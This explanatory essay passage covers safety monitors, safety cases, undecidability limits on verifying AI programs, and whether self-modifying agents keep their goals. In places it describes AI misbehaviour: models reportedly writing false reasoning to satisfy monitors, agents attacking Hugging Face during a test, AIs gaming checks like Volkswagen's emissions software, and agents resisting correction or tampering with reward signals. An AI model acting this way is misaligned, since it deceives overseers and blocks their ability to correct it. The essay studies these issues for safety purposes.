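The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. As with the household robot's braking rule, the owner has to recalculate when that is after replacing the motor, but not after replacing the neural network. A drone that takes half a second to switch controllers and then slows by 4 metres per second every second needs 60 metres to stop if it is flying at 20 metres per second, and 127.5 metres if it is flying at 30 metres per second.

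The backup also needs a safe action it can take. A household robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. People could switch off an AI that only answers questions, but they could safely switch off one that runs a power grid only if they had kept another way to run the grid. As with any safeguard outside the model, the complex controller must not be able to interfere with the monitor. An AI agent might rewrite the collision software, which a neural network that only sets the angle of a rudder can't do.

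### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators began to require them from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, which is more demanding than completing a standard checklist.

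For an AI model, the top claim might be that releasing it won't help criminals break into company networks. The claims supporting it might be that the model lacks the necessary skill, or that its safeguards would block such requests. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results. Writing the argument down lets a critic find the weakest step, but the argument can still be bad. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

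An ordinary safety case also goes out of date. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers revise as a system runs. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI, proposing to link claims to measurements so that a change in a measurement alerts people to the parts of the argument it affects. For example, if a company claims that its model can't break into networks, a higher score on a hacking test would mean people had to review that claim and everything that depends on it.

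This is a clear improvement on a document that nobody rereads, but it works only for evidence that someone thought to measure. If a model hid its abilities during tests, the measurement would not change.

### When AI companies test again

Frontier AI companies have mostly set their own triggers for reassessment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to reassess after a sixfold increase or three months. Nobody had a theory for choosing between these pairs of numbers.

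In February 2026 Anthropic moved to a policy built around risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 relies more on judgement. It applies to new frontier models and to major changes in how people can use an existing one, such as releasing its weights. It also applies to smaller updates that unexpectedly increase capability, but OpenAI has to run some tests to identify them.

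A fixed timetable doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but a lot can change in three months if AI is helping to build its successor. A computing threshold can miss an agent that becomes more capable by writing itself better tools. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. But it lets developers decide which modifications are substantial, as long as they explain how they decide.

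### If the system redesigns itself

These methods assume that people can foresee or detect changes, state limits, and stop the system if it goes wrong. The assumption that people can foresee changes is the least likely to hold if a system redesigns itself in ways its makers haven't thought of. A manufacturer could write "the system will rewrite its planning software" in a change plan but wouldn't know what to test.

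Detecting a change is easier. Engineers can compute a short code from a file, and the code will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file changes. They could use this to confirm that a system's weights and software are still the approved ones. But the code wouldn't show what a change does, and it wouldn't detect instructions the system had left for itself elsewhere, which is one of Yampolskiy's worries.

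Some limits, such as a ban on network access or a cap on computing power, remain meaningful however much the system changes. The limit people care about is "Don't cause serious harm", but no monitor can measure serious harm directly, and any measurable substitute leaves gaps, as it does in a specification for provable safety. People should still be able to stop the system while it runs only on machines that they control and can do without. They may not be able to stop it once it has copied itself elsewhere.

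Regulators could refuse to approve a system that keeps changing. This is a strong option because it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. They could also approve the system without allowing it to change. If a manufacturer's plan for future changes isn't good enough, the FDA can authorise the device in its present form once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. A regulator could likewise approve a capable AI but forbid it to modify itself. Users would lose some improvements, and the regulator would have to check that the system stayed fixed.

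Refusing a licence can prevent harm only if the company needs one before the danger arises. CERRE notes that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only when they were sold would have come too late. A licence for dangerous self-modifying systems would have to cover training and use inside the company. The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would partly do this by letting the government block risky training. The regulator could then refuse a licence because the company couldn't say what its system would become, without first settling whether the system could be controlled.

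## What undecidability theorems show about AI safety

Nobody can write a verifier that correctly reports, for every possible program, whether it is safe, although one would make a regulator's job much easier. The proof comes from work Turing published in 1936 and takes only a few lines, but people often draw far stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

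The halting problem is to find a procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Running the program will reveal that it halts if it does, but a program still running after a year might halt the next day.

Suppose somebody had such a procedure and called it *H*. They could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program *p* and does the following:

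1. It uses *H* to find out whether *p* would halt if *p* received its own code as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary halts.

Now run Contrary on its own code. If *H* predicts that Contrary will halt, Contrary loops forever. If *H* predicts that it will loop forever, Contrary halts. *H* is wrong either way, so no procedure is right about every program. (There is nothing improper about giving a program its own code, which is just text. A word-counting program can count the words in its own code.)

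In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given "non-trivial" feature, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. The theorem doesn't cover features of a program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "delete", which anyone can check.

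No procedure can always predict whether a program will delete a file, because it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any program *p* can be turned into a new one that runs *p* in isolation and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when *p* halts. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial feature of a program's behavior.

### Harm in place of a deleted file

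*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; first released as a preprint in 2016) applies the same construction to AI. It describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program in isolation and, if that program halts, runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm harms people exactly when the other program halts, so no procedure can identify every harmful program.

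"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" bases its conclusion on an unusual definition of containment, under which a control strategy must stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allow every other action. A box that never opened would prevent all the harm but fail this definition, because it would block harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would get out of the box, which is how most people would read the title.

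The proof doesn't depend on superintelligence either. It needs only a machine that can run any program, such as a laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that we run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that they won't cause a catastrophe. They doubt that we can assume the same of superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but they admit that computability theory can't settle it.

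They also compare the task with identifying "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before halting. No procedure can identify them at every size. When the paper came out, mathematicians had settled the question only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled those in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that undecidability still allows the problem to be solved at a given size, but the methods have to keep getting more complicated as the machines get bigger.

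"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" uses Rice's theorem to argue that we may not even know when superintelligence has arrived. This argument is less careful than the rest of the paper. We don't need to test every possible program for intelligence, because we can test the few systems that companies actually build by giving them very hard problems.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes from the same theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". But a machine that can run unpredictable programs doesn't have to run them. For example, a laptop can run any program but is predictable when it runs a calculator.

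### A program that waits for a counterexample

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example than HaltHarm. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. One of the gatekeeper's rules is that no program may ever open a certain safe. The assistant submits a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes.

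Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If he was right, a program that opens the safe only when it finds a counterexample will never open it. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture either, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps, and it passed every time. A similar program, which opened the safe if it found a square of at least one million, failed at step 1,001.

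The Goldbach program could still get a certificate. In September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 20 = 8 + 12, and both 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3) have three prime factors. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved this for sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Astra's computer-checked proof needs neither condition.

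A year ago, no one could certify a program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample to the weaker conjecture. That program is now provably safe, but the assistant could always write another that depends on a different unsolved problem.

### What follows from the theorems

Rice's theorem shows that no verifier finishes with the right answer for every program. It doesn't show that there is a single program for which every verifier gives the wrong answer or never finishes.

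The safety of a single program can't be undecidable. If one verifier always answers "safe" and another always answers "unsafe", one of them is right about that program. Neither is useful, because we wouldn't know which to believe, but the question is decidable as long as a correct verifier exists. The program may still be very hard to understand, or its safety may have no proof from a particular set of axioms, but those problems are different from undecidability.

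Some programs can still be verified. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a two-instruction program that puts a number into memory and returns it. Anyone can confirm by reading this program that it can't open the safe. There are infinitely many programs of this form, one for each number.

A restricted language can do the same for much more useful programs. In a language without loops, every program halts, and if the language has no command for opening the safe, no program written in it can open the safe. Linux lets people add small programs called eBPF extensions to the core of the operating system, but a verifier first rejects any program it can't prove safe, even though that program may be harmless.

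Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs are no help with superintelligence. They think that to help with problems like epidemics and climate change, such a machine would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors, and the state of the world as its input. But not every program in a general language is hard to verify. The seL4 kernel is written mostly in C, which is fully general, and its developers still proved a great deal about it.

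A stronger reply is that a general-purpose AI can run any program its users give it, including the Goldbach program. Nobody could then predict, for every possible request, whether the AI would open the safe. This seems right, but the designer doesn't need that prediction to keep the safe shut, so the theorem isn't an obstacle. They can deny the AI access to the safe, or block every command to open it with a monitor that the AI can't tamper with.

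The theorems show that it is a bad plan to build whatever works best and hope that a universal checker will separate safe systems from dangerous ones afterwards, but they don't show that any particular design is unsafe.

### Whether finite machines escape

Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem doesn't apply to it. A machine with *m* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^*m* possible states. If it is still running after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will loop forever.

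This is of little practical use, because working through that many states is intractable even for a small memory. Pérez-Acle also shows that no shortcut works for every program. A verifier that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory needs roughly *m* bits of memory itself and, on some programs, a number of steps roughly proportional to 2^*m*.

Melo and colleagues therefore want AI that always halts within a *feasible* number of steps, something like 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000. A supercomputer performing a billion billion steps a second would take about two weeks to complete 2^80 steps.

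Developers already cap the length of a language model's answers, so each answer ends. But an AI agent runs the model in a loop and feeds its outputs back in, and the loop may go on forever even though each pass ends. Melo and colleagues propose two remedies. The system could count its steps and, at a limit, enter a final state that it can't leave. Or its goal could include a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward for continuing.

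The step counter is the better idea, because the penalty works only if the system pursues the goal its designers gave it, which is what the verifier was supposed to check. Neither remedy stops a system from doing harm before it halts. A program can launch a missile in a second and then stop, and an agent could use its last permitted step to start another agent that has no limit. Melo and colleagues accept that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

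Gumbau Mezquita objects that assuming machines are finite only moves the difficulty elsewhere. His paper, retitled *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems* in its latest version, supports this with two results. One comes from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in every finite structure. So no general verifier can certify safety across all possible finite computers and surroundings.

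The other result concerns a single finite system. A verifier could in principle search every case, but in the worst case the problem is "PSPACE-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists think that some of those problems take exponentially long. Gumbau Mezquita compares verification to chess, which is finite and so has a correct move in every position, but has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to search.

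Chess also shows why a designer doesn't need a general solution to either problem. A bishop moves diagonally, so one that starts on a white square always stays on white squares. The colour of its square is an invariant, so we can prove this without searching the positions. The same proof works on a board of any size, so it covers infinitely many finite configurations. Unlike a general verifier, which has to handle every statement about every system, a designer has to prove only a few statements about one system and can choose a system that makes them easy to prove.

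Gumbau Mezquita could reply that "this AI will never harm anyone" is less like the colour of a bishop's square than like "White wins from here". He may well be right, and then nobody would be able to verify it in practice. But that would be a fact about this property and this AI, and the theorems don't establish it. He agrees that only the worst cases have to be intractable. (He also applies his argument to self-modification and to AI systems that supervise one another, which raise further questions.)

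### Which rules evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle mainly asks what a gatekeeper can confirm with certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence that a machine can check. He considers three rules for the programs the assistant writes. For each rule, the table shows whether a system of certificates could cover every program that breaks it, and whether one could cover every program that keeps it, without certifying any program wrongly.

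| Rule | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes. Run the program until it opens the safe. | No. It might open the safe at the next step. |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No. One report may lack an entry only because it is slow. | No. Reports that match so far may differ later. |
| Eventually answer every customer | No. A late answer may still arrive. | No. The next customer may never get one. |

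The first row is the most important for AI safety because many safety rules are prohibitions. If a program breaks a prohibition, anyone who watches it for long enough will see the violation. But no system of certificates can prove compliance for every program that complies. Many programs still have certificates, including the two-instruction program.

In general, certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if membership always shows up in a finite record of a program's visible behavior, nothing the program does later can change the verdict, and a machine can list the records that would establish membership. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing rules that a program satisfies by doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This is good advice for keeping records, but such rules can't replace prohibitions, because a program could sign the statement and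 then open the safe.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe. He built such programs for four simple verifiers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each program was less than 950 characters longer than its verifier.

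This gap is less worrying than it sounds, because anyone who trusts the gatekeeper can follow the argument and see that the program is safe, and the program has no practical use.

### Setting a time limit

The gatekeeper could check only whether a program will open the safe within its first *T* steps. This is decidable because the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the program can't do damage.

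No method of judging a program by reading its code is both always right and always faster than running it. Pérez-Acle describes a version of Contrary with a deadline, which runs the gatekeeper's code on its own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program opens the safe, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. Any verdict that the gatekeeper reaches far enough ahead of the deadline is therefore wrong, so a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program would, within a constant factor.

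He tried this on eight gatekeepers, with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. At every limit, the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right and the other seven were wrong, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden command.

Testing an hour-long program in a sandbox first delays its use by only an hour. The bigger difficulty is that Pérez-Acle's safety rule covers one run with one fixed input. A real agent reads web pages and talks to people, so it may behave differently outside the sandbox. To be certain that the agent is safe, the gatekeeper would have to try every input the agent might receive, and there are far too many.

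### A list that is good enough

The gatekeeper can avoid most of this trouble if it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Let *O* be the programs it must admit and *P* all the safe programs. It needs a list *A* that contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*:

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always gives an answer can meet both requirements if and only if some list like this is decidable. Suppose an office needs its assistant to sort tables and draw charts. The list could contain every program written in a small language that has commands only for tables and charts. The gatekeeper would reject some safe programs, but the assistant could still sort the office's tables and draw its charts.

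If the gatekeeper must admit *every* safe program, then *A* must equal *P*, and no such list exists for any of the three rules. This makes the task impossible for a company that insists on running all the harmless code its AI writes, but not for one that only needs charts.

A crude list can reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle classified every possible system of a very simple kind, with three, four or five internal states. A list that admitted only systems without any forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the equivalent list accepted 35.3% of the safe systems with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Better lists would reject fewer safe systems, but they take more work to write and check.

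### Typical programs and adversarial ones

The theorems show that difficult programs exist, but not how common they are. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. He set aside the ones he couldn't classify with certainty. Only about 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately.

He then checked how many unsafe programs a short test would miss. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

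The rule about secrets produced an error that longer tests didn't remove. At every test length of 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on the programs' length. In the longest tests, every program it wrongly rejected published the same endless report in both runs, but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead when the test ended. This error is fairly harmless because it only makes the gatekeeper refuse good programs.

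A short test works very well on random programs, but any test that stops before the time limit fails on a program written to defeat it. Pérez-Acle says that his simulations don't estimate how real AI agents behave. His longest programs had 24 instructions, and nobody designed them to do anything.

It is therefore an open question whether a capable AI would be more like the typical programs or the adversarial ones, and this matters far more than whether a perfect verifier exists. Most code people ask AI systems to write is ordinary, and an AI that wanted to cooperate could make its programs easy to check, so a gatekeeper would then rarely meet a hard case.

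But ordinary programs can be adversarial too, without any logical paradox. Before regulators caught it in 2015, Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. The company knew what the test looked like and had a strong reason to pass it. An AI that developers train and select for passing their checks could come to behave the same way, even if nobody intended it. The unreleased models that reportedly wrote false versions of their reasoning to satisfy monitors are a worrying sign.

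A sound gatekeeper that rejects every program it can't verify won't approve one that breaks its rules, even if the program is adversarial. If an AI submitted the Goldbach program, the gatekeeper would reject it. For programs that an AI writes, undecidability therefore mostly leads us to reject some useful programs rather than accept harmful ones, as long as the gatekeeper's rules cover the harm we care about.

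The AI itself is a harder case because its developers trained its neural network to perform well, not to be easy to verify. A gatekeeper this strict would have to reject the network too. Developers who want to use it anyway have to rely largely on tests, which are much better at catching typical faults than adversarial ones.

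## Whether a self-modifying system can keep its goals

A system that can rewrite itself might pass every test and then change what it is trying to do. In the 2006 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky named two claims that a proof of impossibility would need:

- No AI can keep rewriting itself while its goals stay *knowably* stable.
- No AI's goals can keep a stable link to the effects that people meant them to have.

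Suppose a hospital tells an AI to keep its patients alive. In the first kind of failure, the AI might rewrite itself and start trying to cut costs instead. In the second, it might keep the instruction word for word but come to treat "patients" as database entries, which it could keep "alive" by never deleting them.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. An agent judges every option, including rewriting itself, by the goals it has now. If it changed its goals, its future self would stop working towards the present ones, so the change looks bad by its present goals. For example, a chess program whose goal is to win has no reason to change that goal to losing.

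Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates its future. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug letting it replace its goal with one that gives every position the maximum score. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent expects to win six of its next ten games if it keeps its goal, and none if it replaces the goal, because it would stop trying to win. The table shows how three kinds of agent would score the two options.

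| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, wrongly assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, correctly predicting how it will play | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and changing it, so it might change it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original goal. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

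The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. A real system could try to keep its goals and still damage them in a rewrite it didn't fully understand. So the theorem is good evidence about what such an agent would try to do, but not about whether it would succeed.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent might tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports a win. The agent's goal would be stable, but people would not get the chess they wanted.

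The bigger problem for control is that a realistic agent protects bad goals as firmly as good ones. If its designers made a mistake in the first version, it will resist being fixed. If they meant its goals to improve as it learned about human values, it may modify itself to stop learning about them. Christiano's corrigible agent is meant to avoid this, because its goal is to do whatever its overseer prefers. Preserving that goal would preserve its willingness to accept correction, but the designers would have to get this part of the goal right the first time.

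### When a goal stops referring to anything

A goal may stop making sense even if nobody changes it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learns a better theory of the world. Its designers might have given it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. If its new model doesn't include atoms, the agent has to translate its goal before it can act on it.

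People have had the same difficulty with the definition of death. Doctors used to consider a person dead when their heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Then ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Even a careful reading of the old definition didn't settle whether those patients were dead, so lawmakers had to decide.

In De Blanc's own, much simpler example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for the translation between the old and new models that let each one predict the other as well as possible. It matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end.

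The new middle position was harder to match, and the program matched it about half with the second old position and half with the third. If the goal had been to stand in the left half of the corridor, the middle position would have earned about half marks. That is a sensible compromise, but nobody who wrote the goal chose it. With a goal like "keep patients alive", such a compromise could decide whether doctors treat someone.

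De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc and takes too much computation for large models. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its theories change. But this gives the agent a reason to manipulate the signal.

The agent could instead ask people how to translate its goal. This seems the best answer as long as people can follow the new theory, but they might not understand a theory the agent worked out for itself. De Blanc's problem therefore makes Yudkowsky's second claim plausible for systems that learn far more than we do, but it doesn't prove the claim, because nobody has shown that good translations don't exist.

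### Why an agent can't fully trust its own proofs

An AI might try to keep its goals by proving that its successor would share them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the simplest design fails because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

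Imagine an agent, Alpha, that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It works in a formal system *T*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving things. Alpha is thinking of building Beta, a faster agent that would follow the same rule and also use *T*. Alpha might reason as follows:

1. Beta will act only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. So for anything Beta does, *T* proves that it is safe.
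3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
4. So everything Beta does is safe.

Alpha can't complete this argument, because *T* can't prove the third step. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. If *T* could prove that conditional for every *P*, it would therefore prove every statement, including "this is safe" about every possible action.

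Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true".

1. Add to *T* the assumption that *P* is false. The enlarged system can now prove that *T* doesn't prove *P*.
2. But if *T* doesn't prove *P*, assuming that *P* is false can't lead to a contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
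3. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent system can do that.
4. So assuming that *P* is false does lead to a contradiction, which means that *T* proves *P*.

Alpha could avoid the third step of its argument by proving in advance that each of Beta's actions was safe. But then it would have to do Beta's thinking itself, and Beta would be useless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, as people do when they hire someone who knows more than they do.

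Alpha could also use a stronger formal system than Beta does. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent using *T*₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can trust one that uses *T*₉₈. But each generation can prove less than the one before. After a hundred rewrites the extra axioms are gone, and any further successor would have to give up some of the ordinary mathematics in *T*.

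This doesn't prove Yudkowsky's first claim, because Löb's theorem limits what Alpha can prove about Beta within *T*, and Beta may still be safe. A human designer who believes that *T* is reliable can accept the third step and so trust Beta. The designer could also build Alpha to approve any successor that provably follows the same rule, without requiring Alpha to prove that the rule is a good one. If *T* proves only true things, every agent in the chain would then follow the rule, however long the chain. The agents could never change *T* or their definition of "safe", so the designer would have to be right about both. But mathematicians already rely on axioms whose consistency they can't prove without assuming something stronger, so trusting *T* doesn't seem like a large extra risk.

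### Proof, probability and self-trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. Others are still working on the purely logical version. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe. The program can't prove that it is safe itself, but a small change to the rule restores its self-trust.

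Most recent work replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be able to have high confidence in its own conclusions without contradiction. The main tool is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. These probabilities work like prices in a betting market and keep adjusting so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits. Logical induction also lets a system have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs.

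But beliefs don't determine actions, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face. They prove that, under several assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to leaving itself alone.

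One assumption is that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it considers one choice at a time and expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

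The other assumptions are stronger. A modification can change only one of the agent's responses and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future action will be before it knows what the action is. Demski and colleagues compare this with knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They say such results are still far from providing significant practical advice.

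Their conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because an agent that doesn't prefer to modify itself might still be indifferent and do it anyway. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, but it assumes that the agents know exactly what each modification would do.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, replaces the agent's perfect knowledge with estimates that improve as it learns. Under its assumptions, the advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. This is progress, but a guarantee about the average isn't enough when one mistake could be fatal. An agent that made a mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never stop making mistakes, even though its average number of mistakes per round would fall towards zero. It would make 1,000 mistakes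 in the first million rounds.

Researchers in 2026 have mostly accepted that a system's trust in its successor will be limited. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that the Löbian obstacle prevents a system from fully certifying its successor, but argues that this doesn't rule out self-improvement. Its construction requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem about proof length. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short, and a real machine can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Nobody knows how long these proofs have to be, or therefore how large a machine must be before arguments based on the theorem apply to it.

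All this work concerns agents with a known decision rule. Developers don't know what rule a trained neural network follows, or whether it follows one, so they can't yet apply the theorems to the systems they build.

### Whether anyone can predict the next change

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm could determine in advance if a system will still be safe after it changes. In his framework, an update is a computable rule that turns any program into another. The new program's behavior can depend only on the old program's behavior.

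For example, suppose a program is safe if it never sends the number 13, which opens a vault, and suppose the update adds 1 to every number a program sends. A program that always sends 12 is safe now but will be unsafe after the update.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that for a certain kind of update, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. Rice's theorem applies because staying safe or staying unsafe after the update is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

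His example of a program whose safety status stays the same after the update is one that never produces any output. He assumes that this program is unsafe both before and after the update, which is strange because a program that does nothing is usually as safe as a program can be. The proof works without this assumption. If the program is safe both before and after the update, its status still stays the same. The status of the program that sends 12 still changes, so Rice's theorem still applies.

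The revised theorem is also more useful, because it covers cases where we already know the present system is safe. Given any program *p*, we can write a new one that runs *p* without sending anything, then sends 12 if *p* halts. The new program is safe now, because it never sends 13. After the update, it will send 13 if *p* halts and nothing if *p* doesn't. Anyone who could always predict whether such programs would remain safe could therefore solve the halting problem.

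The original theorem doesn't establish this. In one of Gumbau Mezquita's examples, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update makes it give an answer only for the input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so we can easily predict what will happen to any program we know is safe now.

He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. This doesn't follow from either version of the theorem. In the example with the safe, a program that always sends 14 will send 15 after one update, 16 after two and so on. It keeps changing forever, and it obviously never sends 13. (If we also require safe programs to answer every input, this example meets all the conditions of his original theorem.)

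A fixed filter can do the same for much more complicated programs. If a filter between the program and the safe replaces every 13 with a 0, the system as a whole will never send 13, even if the program keeps rewriting itself forever in ways that nobody can predict. The certificate stays valid through all these changes, but it covers only what the filter enforces, and only while the program can't alter or bypass the filter.

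Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system with this kind of protective shield, but says that such a system gives up some of its capacity for self-improvement. It does, but the loss could be very small, since a program behind the filter could still learn chemistry or design a better version of itself. If he replied that a truly general system must be free to make *any* change, including removing the filter, his conclusion would be nearly true by definition, because "any change" includes harmful ones.

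He also treats a system that has stopped changing as narrow rather than general. Most people don't use the words this way, because a model with fixed weights may still be able to do most intellectual tasks. So even if he were right that only unchanging systems can have lasting certificates, people could still certify a very capable AI and then leave it unchanged.

### Proofs of benefit and tests of benefit

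In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that this will increase its expected score, as measured by its present goal. It is therefore much like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, except that it also requires proof.

Requiring a proof protects the machine against changes that merely look good, provided its axioms are true and its goal is the right one. But the machine makes no change when it can't find a proof. The most important proofs would concern a new version that would go on to rewrite itself, and Löb's theorem makes those proofs difficult.

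In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proven beneficial in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent but confuse another.

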